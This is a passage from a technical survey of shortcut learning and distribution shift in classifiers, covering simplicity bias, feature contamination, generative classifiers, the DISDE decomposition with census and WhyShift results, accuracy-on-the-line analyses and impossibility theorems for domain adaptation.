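These accounts treat the stable feature and the shortcut as equally easy to extract. In photographs they may not be, since colour can distinguish water from forest but a bird's species depends on finer details of shape. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when the decision boundary it needs has fewer straight pieces. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce networks that rely on the simplest features.

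In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other, and both halves always agreed with the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their predictions, but replacing the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn.

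These networks lost no accuracy on source data by ignoring the photographs, but in an experiment by Shah and colleagues, the bias lowered source accuracy too. One feature could predict the label 95% of the time with a straight boundary. Along the other features, the two classes alternated in seven bands, which predicted the label perfectly. Small networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new source data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. With the simple feature present, training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so the networks had probably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature misclassified, much as the linear model did.

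Shah and colleagues suggest that the spurious features in real datasets tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for backgrounds but remains a hypothesis. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes what a network learns early and does not explain why it fails to learn the better feature later. Simplicity bias also cannot explain their linear experiment, where both features are equally simple.

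*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the later stage. In its problem, the label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone. A third bit, the shortcut, usually matches the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Most examples then have large margins and contribute little to further updates, so the weights that would compare the two bits stay small.

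If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as the number of input bits grows. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent. Every training batch is new, so memorisation does not cause this failure. When the exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary results suggest that the network eventually learns the correct rule too, but keeps the shortcut in separate units. Last-layer retraining, a fix that uses labelled data, depends on the network having learned both features.

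A bias towards simplicity can do harm even when the data contain no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) attributes accuracy gaps between groups in balanced data to one group being more complex for the model to fit.

### Feature contamination

All the accounts of shortcut learning above begin with a cue that predicts the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that networks can fail in a new domain without such a cue. In their model, each input combines core features, which determine the label, with background features, which are independent of the label and so are not spurious features. The background features are positive in the source domain and negative in the target. The labelling rule does not change, so this is covariate shift.

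The failure comes from the ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs its weighted sum of inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. It develops in four steps:

1. With random starting weights, each unit responds slightly more to one class than to the other.
2. Training strengthens this difference until many units are active for almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other.
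3. Only examples that activate a unit change its weights. The unit therefore accumulates the average background of its own class, and nothing from the other class cancels it.
4. In the target, the negative background lowers the unit's sum. If the sum falls below zero, the unit switches off and its response to the core features disappears too.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network's loss approaches zero on the source distribution but stays substantial on the target distribution. They also prove that a linear network does not have this problem, because both classes update every unit and their backgrounds cancel. Feature contamination therefore cannot explain the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, and the maximum-margin account does not cover the case Zhang and colleagues describe.

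Zhang and colleagues' evidence from large networks is less direct. They took image encoders such as CLIP, which copes unusually well with new domains, and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce the encoders' outputs on source images. The copies performed about as well as the originals on source data. On variants of ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did worse on two other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in the originals' outputs should affect copies and originals equally. However, a copy could also learn new shortcuts from cues that predict the original's output only on the source images.

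Nagarajan and colleagues report a result that fits feature contamination better. They added a line to every training photograph regardless of its label, and a ResNet lost at least 27 points of accuracy when they made the line brighter at test time. But a cue that looks unrelated to the label may still predict it in a form that people do not notice. In another experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and label, and accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test image was green. They traced this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

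In Zhang and colleagues' model, target backgrounds also lie outside the training range. This is more like a new camera or an unfamiliar stain than like Waterbirds, where both backgrounds appear in training and errors concentrate on mismatched pairs of bird and background. Feature contamination may add to those errors, but a background unrelated to the label does not explain why they concentrate on mismatched pairs.

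### Generative classifiers

If training creates the dependence on a shortcut, a different training objective should change it, even on the same data. Li and colleagues tested this with generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label with the largest p(x|y)·p(y). So it has to model the whole input, including the bird, even when the background already predicts the label.

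The image classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify an image, the program adds noise to it, runs the model once with each possible label and chooses the label with which the model removes the noise best. The text classifier was a language model trained on comments that each began with a marker for the label.

The table compares these classifiers with ordinary ones. FMoW consists of satellite images, and its target images come from a different period. The target columns give accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

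| Dataset | Ordinary, source | Ordinary, target | Generative, source | Generative, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

All these classifiers were trained from scratch, so the figures are not comparable with those of Puli and colleagues. The generative classifiers did better on all five targets, by varying amounts. On CelebA, an ordinary network trained with balanced classes reached 68.9%, only half a point less than the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the gain came with a loss of almost 11 points on source data.

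Measurements during training on CivilComments support the proposed explanation. The majority examples soon stopped producing large updates in the ordinary classifier, but both groups kept producing them throughout training in the generative one. Li and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations. Larger ordinary networks did not close the gap on images. On CivilComments, an ordinary classifier that also learned to model the text without the label scored 35.4% on the worst group, about the same as one that did not, while a generative classifier with the same architecture and size scored 61.4%.

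The diffusion models did have one advantage from outside the training data, a pretrained component that compresses each image. Replacing it with a simple statistical compression fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost twice the ordinary classifier's score. On Camelyon17, the replacement did better than the original, at 93.8%.

Generative classifiers do not always avoid shortcuts. In a simplified problem with a core feature, a shortcut and noise, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands. But when Li and colleagues made the core feature vary four times as much within each class, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both source and target data. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on the features that are most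 consistent within a class, so they could still rely on a very consistent shortcut. Classifying one Waterbirds image also takes 200 runs of the diffusion model, and Li and colleagues describe the computation required as "currently impractically high".

### What the shift changes and what training changes

The linear model of Puli and colleagues lets us separate the effect of the model's weights from the effect of the shift. The model is right on about 90% of inputs where the shortcut matches the label and about 30% where it does not. Its accuracy is therefore about 84% on new source data, where 90% of inputs match, and about 36% on target data, where 10% match. The weights are the same in both cases. The model already fails on most of the exceptions in the source data, and the shift only makes such inputs more common.

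Training on the same examples with a margin-control loss produces a model that is right in both groups. When the stable feature determines the label, training therefore creates the dependence on the shortcut, and the shift exposes it. The data also matter, because the dependence forms only if the shortcut predicts the label and exceptions are scarce. In this example, accuracy on an ordinary source test set would have indicated a problem, since 84% is below the 90% that the shortcut alone would achieve, but the average would not have shown which feature was responsible.

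## How much of the failure comes from changed correlations

In the linear model of Puli and colleagues, the whole drop in accuracy comes from covariate shift by construction. When a real classifier is used in a new hospital or state, nobody knows in advance whether the same is true, and p(x) and p(y|x) may well change together. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE) for splitting an observed drop into the parts due to each change.

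### Splitting a drop into three terms

R_P(x) is the classifier's average loss at input x when labels follow the source p(y|x), and R_Q(x) is its average loss at the same input when labels follow the target p(y|x). If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these are error rates. Concept shift appears as a difference between R_P(x) and R_Q(x). The comparison is possible only at inputs that occur in both domains.

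Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two on a third, artificial distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both domains. If p and q are the source and target densities of x, its density is

s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

When one density is much smaller than the other, this is close to the smaller one, so an input that is rare in either domain counts for little. The drop then splits into three terms:

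target loss − source loss = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Here E_P, E_S and E_Q are averages over source, shared and target inputs.

- The first term keeps the source labelling and moves from source inputs to shared ones. It is large if the inputs that both domains have in common are harder than typical source inputs.
- The second term keeps the inputs fixed and changes the labelling, so it measures concept shift.
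- The third term keeps the target labelling and moves from shared inputs to target ones. It is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

Nobody can collect examples from S directly, but reweighting real examples gives the same averages:

1. Train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs.
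2. Weight each source example by the estimated probability that its input came from the target, and each target example by the probability that its input came from the source. (This assumes equal numbers of each. Otherwise the weights need a correction.)
3. Compute the original classifier's weighted average loss on each set. These are the estimates of E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
4. Subtract to get the three terms.

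Step 3 needs labels for the target examples, so DISDE is useful for diagnosis when there is enough labelled target data to evaluate a model but not enough to train a new one. It also works only for losses that are averages over examples, which excludes worst-group accuracy.

### Overlap, and what the covariate terms contain

The method needs the two input distributions to overlap. If they share no inputs, S does not exist and the decomposition is invalid. If they overlap only in part, the concept-shift term describes only that part. This requirement is hard to meet with images, because a network can often identify the camera or hospital from the pixels, as the pneumonia model described by Geirhos and colleagues did. Almost all the weights are then close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few unusual images. For images, Cai and colleagues compare a network's internal features instead of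 the pixels.

The result is easy to misread when the question is about surface cues. Take the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST and a rule that predicts from the colour alone. The rule's error rises from 10% in the source to 90% in the target, however reliable the digit is. The shared distribution gives all four combinations of digit and colour equal weight, and the formula gives the following split in percentage points:

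| Term | Digit agrees with label 75% of the time | Digit always agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, source to shared | 4.3 | 40 |
| Concept shift | 71.4 | 0 |
| Covariate shift, shared to target | 4.3 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

The rule and the change in colour are the same in both columns, but concept shift accounts for 89% of the drop in one and none of it in the other. A large concept-shift term is good evidence that p(y|x) changed, but the classifier may still have relied on spurious features when the term is small.

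### Census examples with known causes

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose cause they knew. The task was to predict from census data whether a person has a job. In one test they trained a model on data from West Virginia, leaving educational attainment out of the inputs, and used it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. In two other tests they trained on samples with too many young people and used the model on the general population.

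| Source → target | Source to shared | Concept shift | Shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 → everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 → everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The figures are percentage points, with standard errors of about one point or less in most cases. The largest term matches the known cause in each test. When Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In the third test, they reweighted the existing training data, and accuracy on the general population rose from 69% to 80%.

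The second row also shows how DISDE handles inputs with no counterpart in the source. The training data contained nobody over 25, so there was no source p(y|x) for older people to compare with. DISDE counts errors on older people as covariate shift by definition. It cannot show whether a model trained on source data that included older people would have found the same relationship between their circumstances and employment.

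### WhyShift

In a 2023 conference paper, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE on a larger scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, contains five tabular datasets. Three come from the US census, and the other two record taxi rides and traffic accidents. For each pair of domains they examined closely, they trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and used the best-performing XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) to split the drop in performance.

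| Prediction task | Source → target | Drop in points | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
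| Severity of an accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how closely the source and target accuracies of all the trained models follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit. Liu and colleagues built the last pair by sampling people by age, because covariate shift dominated so few of the natural pairs.

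The paper's main finding covers 169 source-target pairs. According to the introduction, all 169 have performance drops above 8 points, and 80% of them are primarily due to concept shift. In a later passage, concept shift accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%.

The figure of 169 pairs with large drops is probably wrong. The same introduction gives 169 as the number of possible pairs in the chosen settings, which matches the total from the listed domains. One of these pairs, New York in 2010 and 2017, has a drop of only 6.4 points. Neither 87.2% nor 70.2% corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169, but they would fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47. The number of pairs behind the percentages is therefore uncertain, though concept shift dominates whichever total is correct.

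The detailed figures above come from the 2023 paper, which has since gone through several revisions. The July 2024 version, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, still finds that concept shift is the most common kind, and adds that methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones. The latest version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (August 2025), covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and also finds that concept shift is the most common.

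In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to 7,650 pairs, using every state as a source for three census tasks, and again found mainly concept shift. The 2023 result is therefore unlikely to have depended on the choice of California, Mississippi and Nebraska as sources. The 2024 result is not independent evidence about other kinds of data, since the two research groups overlap and both use the census. Of the 169 pairs in WhyShift, 150 compare one US state or territory with another on a census question.

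The amount of concept shift a study finds also depends on which datasets and groups it compares. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five popular tabular benchmarks and tested them on the smallest. They measured how much each model's error on the smallest group exceeded that of the best model for that group. The excess was small, which suggests that p(y|x) changed little between the groups. A researcher who studied only these benchmarks would have concluded that concept shift is a minor problem in tabular data.

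### California to Puerto Rico

Concept shift accounts for about nine of the 10.3 points lost between California and Puerto Rico. People with the same recorded age, education, occupation and hours have different chances of earning $50,000 in the two places. To find where this difference was greatest, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each domain, weighting both towards shared inputs, then trained a small decision tree to predict how far the two models disagreed. The tree predicted the most disagreement for college-educated people who work full time in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education.

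Such jobs usually require a lot of communication. English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language contributed to the drop in accuracy. The original dataset had no language variable, so they added each person's English proficiency from the underlying census survey and retrained on California. The drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy stayed at about 81% in California and rose from about 72% to about 80% in Puerto Rico, where all 22 methods improved.

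English proficiency had been an omitted variable. Once it is part of x, the model compares people in Puerto Rico with Californians who speak English about as well.

This does not establish that language causes the difference in income. A model trained in California could learn that people with limited English earn less there. It would then predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, where such people are much more common. This would improve its accuracy if incomes there are lower, even if language is not the reason. Liu and colleagues say only that the missing variable may be one cause. The extended model did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota. The variable helps where the population differs in language, so it removes only one source of concept shift.

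They also added 250 labelled examples from the target to the training data. Examples from the group the tree had identified helped more than randomly drawn ones, which supports the claim that the tree had found a real difference.

### Why images and text should differ

Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images and text than in tabular data, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to predict the label. They make an exception for data with severe label noise. WhyShift contains only tabular data, so it does not test this expectation.

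Cai and colleagues made one measurement on images, using a network trained on FMoW satellite images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, which also came from a different mix of regions. Using features from the network's second-to-last layer, they attributed 2.8 and 4.6 points of the drop to the two covariate terms and −0.04 points (standard error 0.4) to concept shift. The concept-shift term is a net figure, so gains on some images could cancel losses on others, but the result agrees with what Liu and colleagues expect.

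The same experiment shows that trying to remove covariate shift can produce concept shift. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images to train a network to produce features from which a second network cannot distinguish the two domains. This reduced the covariate terms to 0.3 and 1.5 points, but the concept-shift term rose to 5.3 points, and the network was no more accurate on the target than the ordinary one. The images and their correct labels were the same, but making the features similar across domains had changed the relationship between features and labels.

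If concept shift is rare in images, most failures of image classifiers come from covariate shift. DISDE does not show how many of these failures involve a surface cue, because a bird on an unusual background and a blurred photograph both count as covariate shift. The evidence on this point comes from comparing many models.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared the source and target accuracies of many models. Across a range of benchmarks, models that were more accurate on the source were also more accurate on the target, and the points lay close to a straight line. The usual definition first applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to both accuracies. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Accuracy is on the line if, for every model in the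 comparison,

Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy)

with a positive. If a is negative, models that do better on the source do worse on the target.

Researchers often took an upward-sloping line between source and target accuracy as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They reasoned that if models differed mainly in how much they relied on a cue that helps in the source and hurts in the target, the line would slope downwards, because the models that relied on it most would have the best source accuracy and the worst target accuracy. Since the lines on standard benchmarks slope upwards, they concluded that few models got their source accuracy from such cues.

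The line can be positive even when the failure is large, because all the models can lose 20 points in the target and still keep their order. The line describes differences between models, so it cannot reveal a dependence that they all share to the same degree.

The relationship between source and target performance is also less regular in tabular data. In WhyShift, its R² is at most 0.51 for the five pairs in which concept shift dominates, and 0.75 and 0.84 for the other two. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, concludes that source and target performance are correlated only when covariate shift dominates. Seven pairs are few for such a general rule, and they do not follow it exactly. The taxi pair's shift is entirely concept shift, but its R² is higher than that of the other four pairs in which concept shift dominates, which have less of it. *Benchmarking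 Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a linear trend on 15 other tabular tasks.

### Subsets where the relationship reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the positive line between source and target accuracy often results from averaging. For example, suppose a cue matches the label in 95% of source images and 80% of target images. Model A is right on 85% of matching images and 70% of mismatched ones. Model B relies more on the cue and is right on 95% and 50% respectively. Going from A to B raises source accuracy from 84% to 93% and target accuracy from 82% to 86%, so the two models lie on an upward line even though accuracy on the mismatched fifth of the target images falls from 70% to 50%.

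In real benchmarks nobody has marked the mismatched images, and often nobody knows what the cue is. Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches for such images from the models' answers alone:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the source data and measure the source accuracy of each.
2. Record which models classify each target example correctly.
3. Fix a subset size and search for the target examples that make the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the subset as negative as possible. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for departing from the chosen size.
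4. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples again, with models that played no part in choosing them.

The table gives the largest subset for each benchmark on which the correlation was still −0.3 or lower. The percentages follow from the counts.

| Benchmark | Target examples | Largest reversing subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
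| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-rays have a subset larger than half the test set on which the correlation reverses. It is 0.86 over all target images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. On the wildlife photographs, the correlation is 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a selection of 1,000. That selection includes partly hidden animals and infrared images, and excludes photographs that resemble the training data, with animals in the centre of a daylight scene.

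A selected subset could differ from the rest in a trivial way, such as containing mostly one class. Salaudeen and colleagues checked this for the X-rays. Scans without a finding made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole set. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61%, and the subset also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. For the other image collections, they asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed, but the descriptions were not consistent enough to identify the cues.

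Teney, Lin and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that some real datasets are exceptions, with no positive line when the comparison includes a more diverse set of models. They kept the test set whole, so the choice of test examples cannot explain their result.

### Whether the method of selection weakens the result

OODSelect chooses examples because they show a reversal, so finding a reversal among them is not surprising in itself. With thousands of examples to choose from, weaker models will do better than stronger ones on some by chance. The researchers' checks are therefore needed to narrow down the possible explanations.

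Chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because it persisted in models that were not used to select the examples. It was weaker but still present when these models had entirely different architectures from the ones used for selection. Difficulty alone does not explain the reversal either, because the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often misclassified. On random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive.

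Wrong labels are harder to exclude. If someone has labelled a healthy X-ray as diseased, a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong, and this will be true of new models too. The check on frequently misclassified examples does not exclude wrong labels, because weak models may often agree with them by luck. A difference in how two hospitals define a finding would have the same effect, and the reversal would then come from concept shift rather than a surface cue.

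Another experiment is evidence against wrong labels as the main explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify without training on the source data. The models with higher source accuracy also had higher accuracy on the selected examples, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. If the labels were wrong, the more accurate models should have done worse on those examples. The result is consistent with the reversal coming from cues that models learn from the source data. But the training data of some vision-language models may have included these public datasets, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness.

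The sizes of the subsets are much weaker evidence than their existence. An example that every model gets right adds the same amount to every model's score, so it hardly affects the correlation. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 examples falls from 60% to 40% as source accuracy rises. If we add 9,000 examples that every model classifies correctly, accuracy on all 10,000 falls from 96% to 94%, and the correlation is still strongly negative. The 77% figure for chest X-rays therefore does not mean that a spurious feature harms predictions for 77% of patients.

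Correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is lost. Accuracy on the whole X-ray set rises with source accuracy, so the other 23% of images must gain more than about three points for each point lost on the selected 77%. The average loss on the selected images may be small.

Running the same search on held-out source data would help. A classifier trained on Waterbirds does badly on waterbirds on land even without a shift, so a reversing subset may reflect minority groups that exist in both domains. Finding subsets of similar size in the source data would still suggest shortcut learning, but it would give little information about how much the shift contributed.

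The selection therefore weakens any estimate of how common harmful cues are. The objection to the original argument still holds, because the example of models A and B proves, without any selection, that harmful correlations can be present even when the line over a whole test set is positive.

Researchers disagree partly because they define "spurious" differently. Some hold that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on average in the target. This report calls a correlation spurious if its strength has changed, even if a classifier that ignored it would lose accuracy on the target. Salaudeen and colleagues object that average accuracy is a narrow standard. A correlation that reflects a historical bias, such as the link between occupation and gender, may hold in both the training data and the benchmark and still harm the people who do not fit it.

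### Benchmarks that cannot reward a repair

On a benchmark with a positive line, a fix that makes a model less dependent on the cue can look like a failure. In the example above, model B depends more on the cue than model A but scores four points higher on the target, so a method that turned B into A would reduce the dependence and lower target accuracy by four points. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for preferring benchmarks without a positive line.

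Several studies have found that no method designed for new domains consistently beats ordinary training on the standard benchmarks. The methods may not work, or they may reduce a reliance on spurious correlations that does not lower accuracy on these test sets. Average accuracy on such a benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Choosing benchmarks where the line slopes downwards selects the cases in which ignoring the cue improves accuracy. Success on these benchmarks therefore shows that a method can reduce dependence on the cue, but not that doing so will raise accuracy in a typical deployment. The argument's first author also led the work on OODSelect, so the two papers are not independent. However, the argument about benchmarks requires only that a test set can contain too few mismatched examples to affect the average, so it does not depend on the sizes of the OODSelect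 subsets.

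## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Input-side fixes use no target labels, so they can learn at most p(x), the distribution of the target's inputs. Two targets can have the same p(x) and still require different predictions. An input-side fix then produces the same classifier for both, and it can favour the right target only by assuming something about the labels.

### Two targets with identical inputs

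In the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, for example, the two labels are again equally common, and the digit and colour values are independent given the label. In the first target, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour agrees with it 90% of the time. In the second target, these rates are swapped.

The two values match when both agree with the label or both disagree with it. In the first target, they match in 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of images. The second target swaps the two reliabilities, so the values also match in 70% of its images.

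| Digit value | Colour value | Share of images, both targets | p(y=1), first target | p(y=1), second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The best rule uses the colour in the first target and the digit in the second. Each rule scores 90% in the target where it is best and 75% in the other.

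More unlabelled images would not help, because the two targets have identical input distributions. When the two values differ, a prediction that has a 75% chance of being right in one target has a 25% chance in the other. A rule's accuracies in the two targets therefore add up to at most 165%, so no method can guarantee more than 82.5% in both.

The first target is also identical to the source in the earlier ColoredMNIST calculation. If engineers move a classifier from that source to the second target, comparing the inputs will show no shift, even though p(y|x) has changed for 30% of the images.

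Many other targets fit the same inputs. If the digit agrees with the label with probability a and the colour with probability b, the two values match on 70% of images whenever (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.4. This single equation has two unknowns, so it has many solutions. One is a = 0.25 and b = 0.10, which reverses every label in the first target. But anyone who knows a can solve for b, and some adaptation methods work this way.

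### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that measuring how well an existing classifier does in the target is, in general, no easier than finding a better one. Suppose we know the source distribution of inputs and labels and the target p(x) exactly. We can then determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x) for the target.

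To prove the "only if" part, they take two candidates for p(y|x) and build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under the first candidate than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less probable. This classifier has a higher error under the first candidate than under the second, and the unlabelled data cannot show which candidate is true. For the two targets above, this classifier is the digit rule, which has an error of 25% in the first and 10% in the second.

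The result covers arbitrary classifiers, so particular ones can be exceptions. For example, a rule that predicts 1 unless both values are 0 scores 82.5% in both targets.

Unlabelled inputs can leave a classifier's accuracy undetermined even when only a few kinds of shift are possible. Suppose half the mail in the source is spam, and a certain word appears in 80% of spam and 20% of ordinary mail. In a new inbox, 32% of messages contain the word. Under covariate shift, a message with the word is still spam 80% of the time and one without it 20% of the time, so 39% of the inbox is spam. Under label shift, the word still appears in 80% of spam and 20% of ordinary mail, so only 20% of the inbox is spam. A filter that lets everything through is therefore 61% accurate under covariate shift and 80% accurate under label shift.

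Garg and colleagues make the same point with two bell curves, but they state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. In the spam example, a filter that blocks exactly the messages with the word is 80% accurate under both assumptions. Their conclusion still holds, because it only requires the errors to differ for some classifier.

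They also propose a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold. Across benchmarks including ImageNet-C and *WILDS*, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But for a colour rule trained on the ColoredMNIST source, it would estimate 90% accuracy in both targets above, which is 15 points too high in the second. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every such method, must fail on some shifts.

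### The impossibility theorems

In both the spam example and the two-target example, p(y|x) may have changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether unlabelled inputs are enough when we know that p(y|x) has stayed the same. Their results apply to any algorithm that learns from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, however many it has of each.

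Earlier work had established a bound for a classifier from a given family, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state in a form that, apart from sampling error, is

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

The quantity d measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in the family can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can achieve. We can estimate d from unlabelled inputs but not λ, which depends on the target labels.

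If d and λ are both small, training on the source is enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. For every algorithm, there is a problem with covariate shift and a small λ on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier with a target error of 50% or more. The same is true if d is small instead of λ. The problem can differ between algorithms.

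A version of Waterbirds without exceptions illustrates the case where λ is small. Suppose every source image shows a bird on its usual background and every target image shows one on the other background. The source labels are consistent with a labelling that follows the bird and with one that follows the background. Under either labelling, the matching rule makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. But d is as large as possible, because the two rules always agree in the source and never in the target. The unlabelled images cannot show which labelling is right.

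For the case where d is small, Ben-David and colleagues place the inputs at closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. The rules in the family each have a single cutoff, so they can barely distinguish the two sets. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's error rates under these two labellings add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

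In these examples, covariate shift holds only because no input occurs in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues note that the difficulty remains if each target input has a very small probability in the source, because a finite sample would probably not contain it. Photographs pose the same difficulty, since two are almost never identical pixel for pixel. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, almost any target labels are consistent with covariate shift. Covariate shift is a useful assumption only if we also assume that similar images have similar labels. For Waterbirds, "similar" would have to describe the bird, not the background.

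### Importance weighting and overlap

When the two domains do overlap, covariate shift is a useful assumption. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, start from the fact that the target loss equals the source loss with each example weighted by p_target(x, y)/p_source(x, y). Under covariate shift p(y|x) cancels, which leaves a weight that depends only on the input:

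w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

If we weight the source examples by w(x), their average loss estimates the target loss, and we can use that estimate to evaluate a classifier or train a new one.

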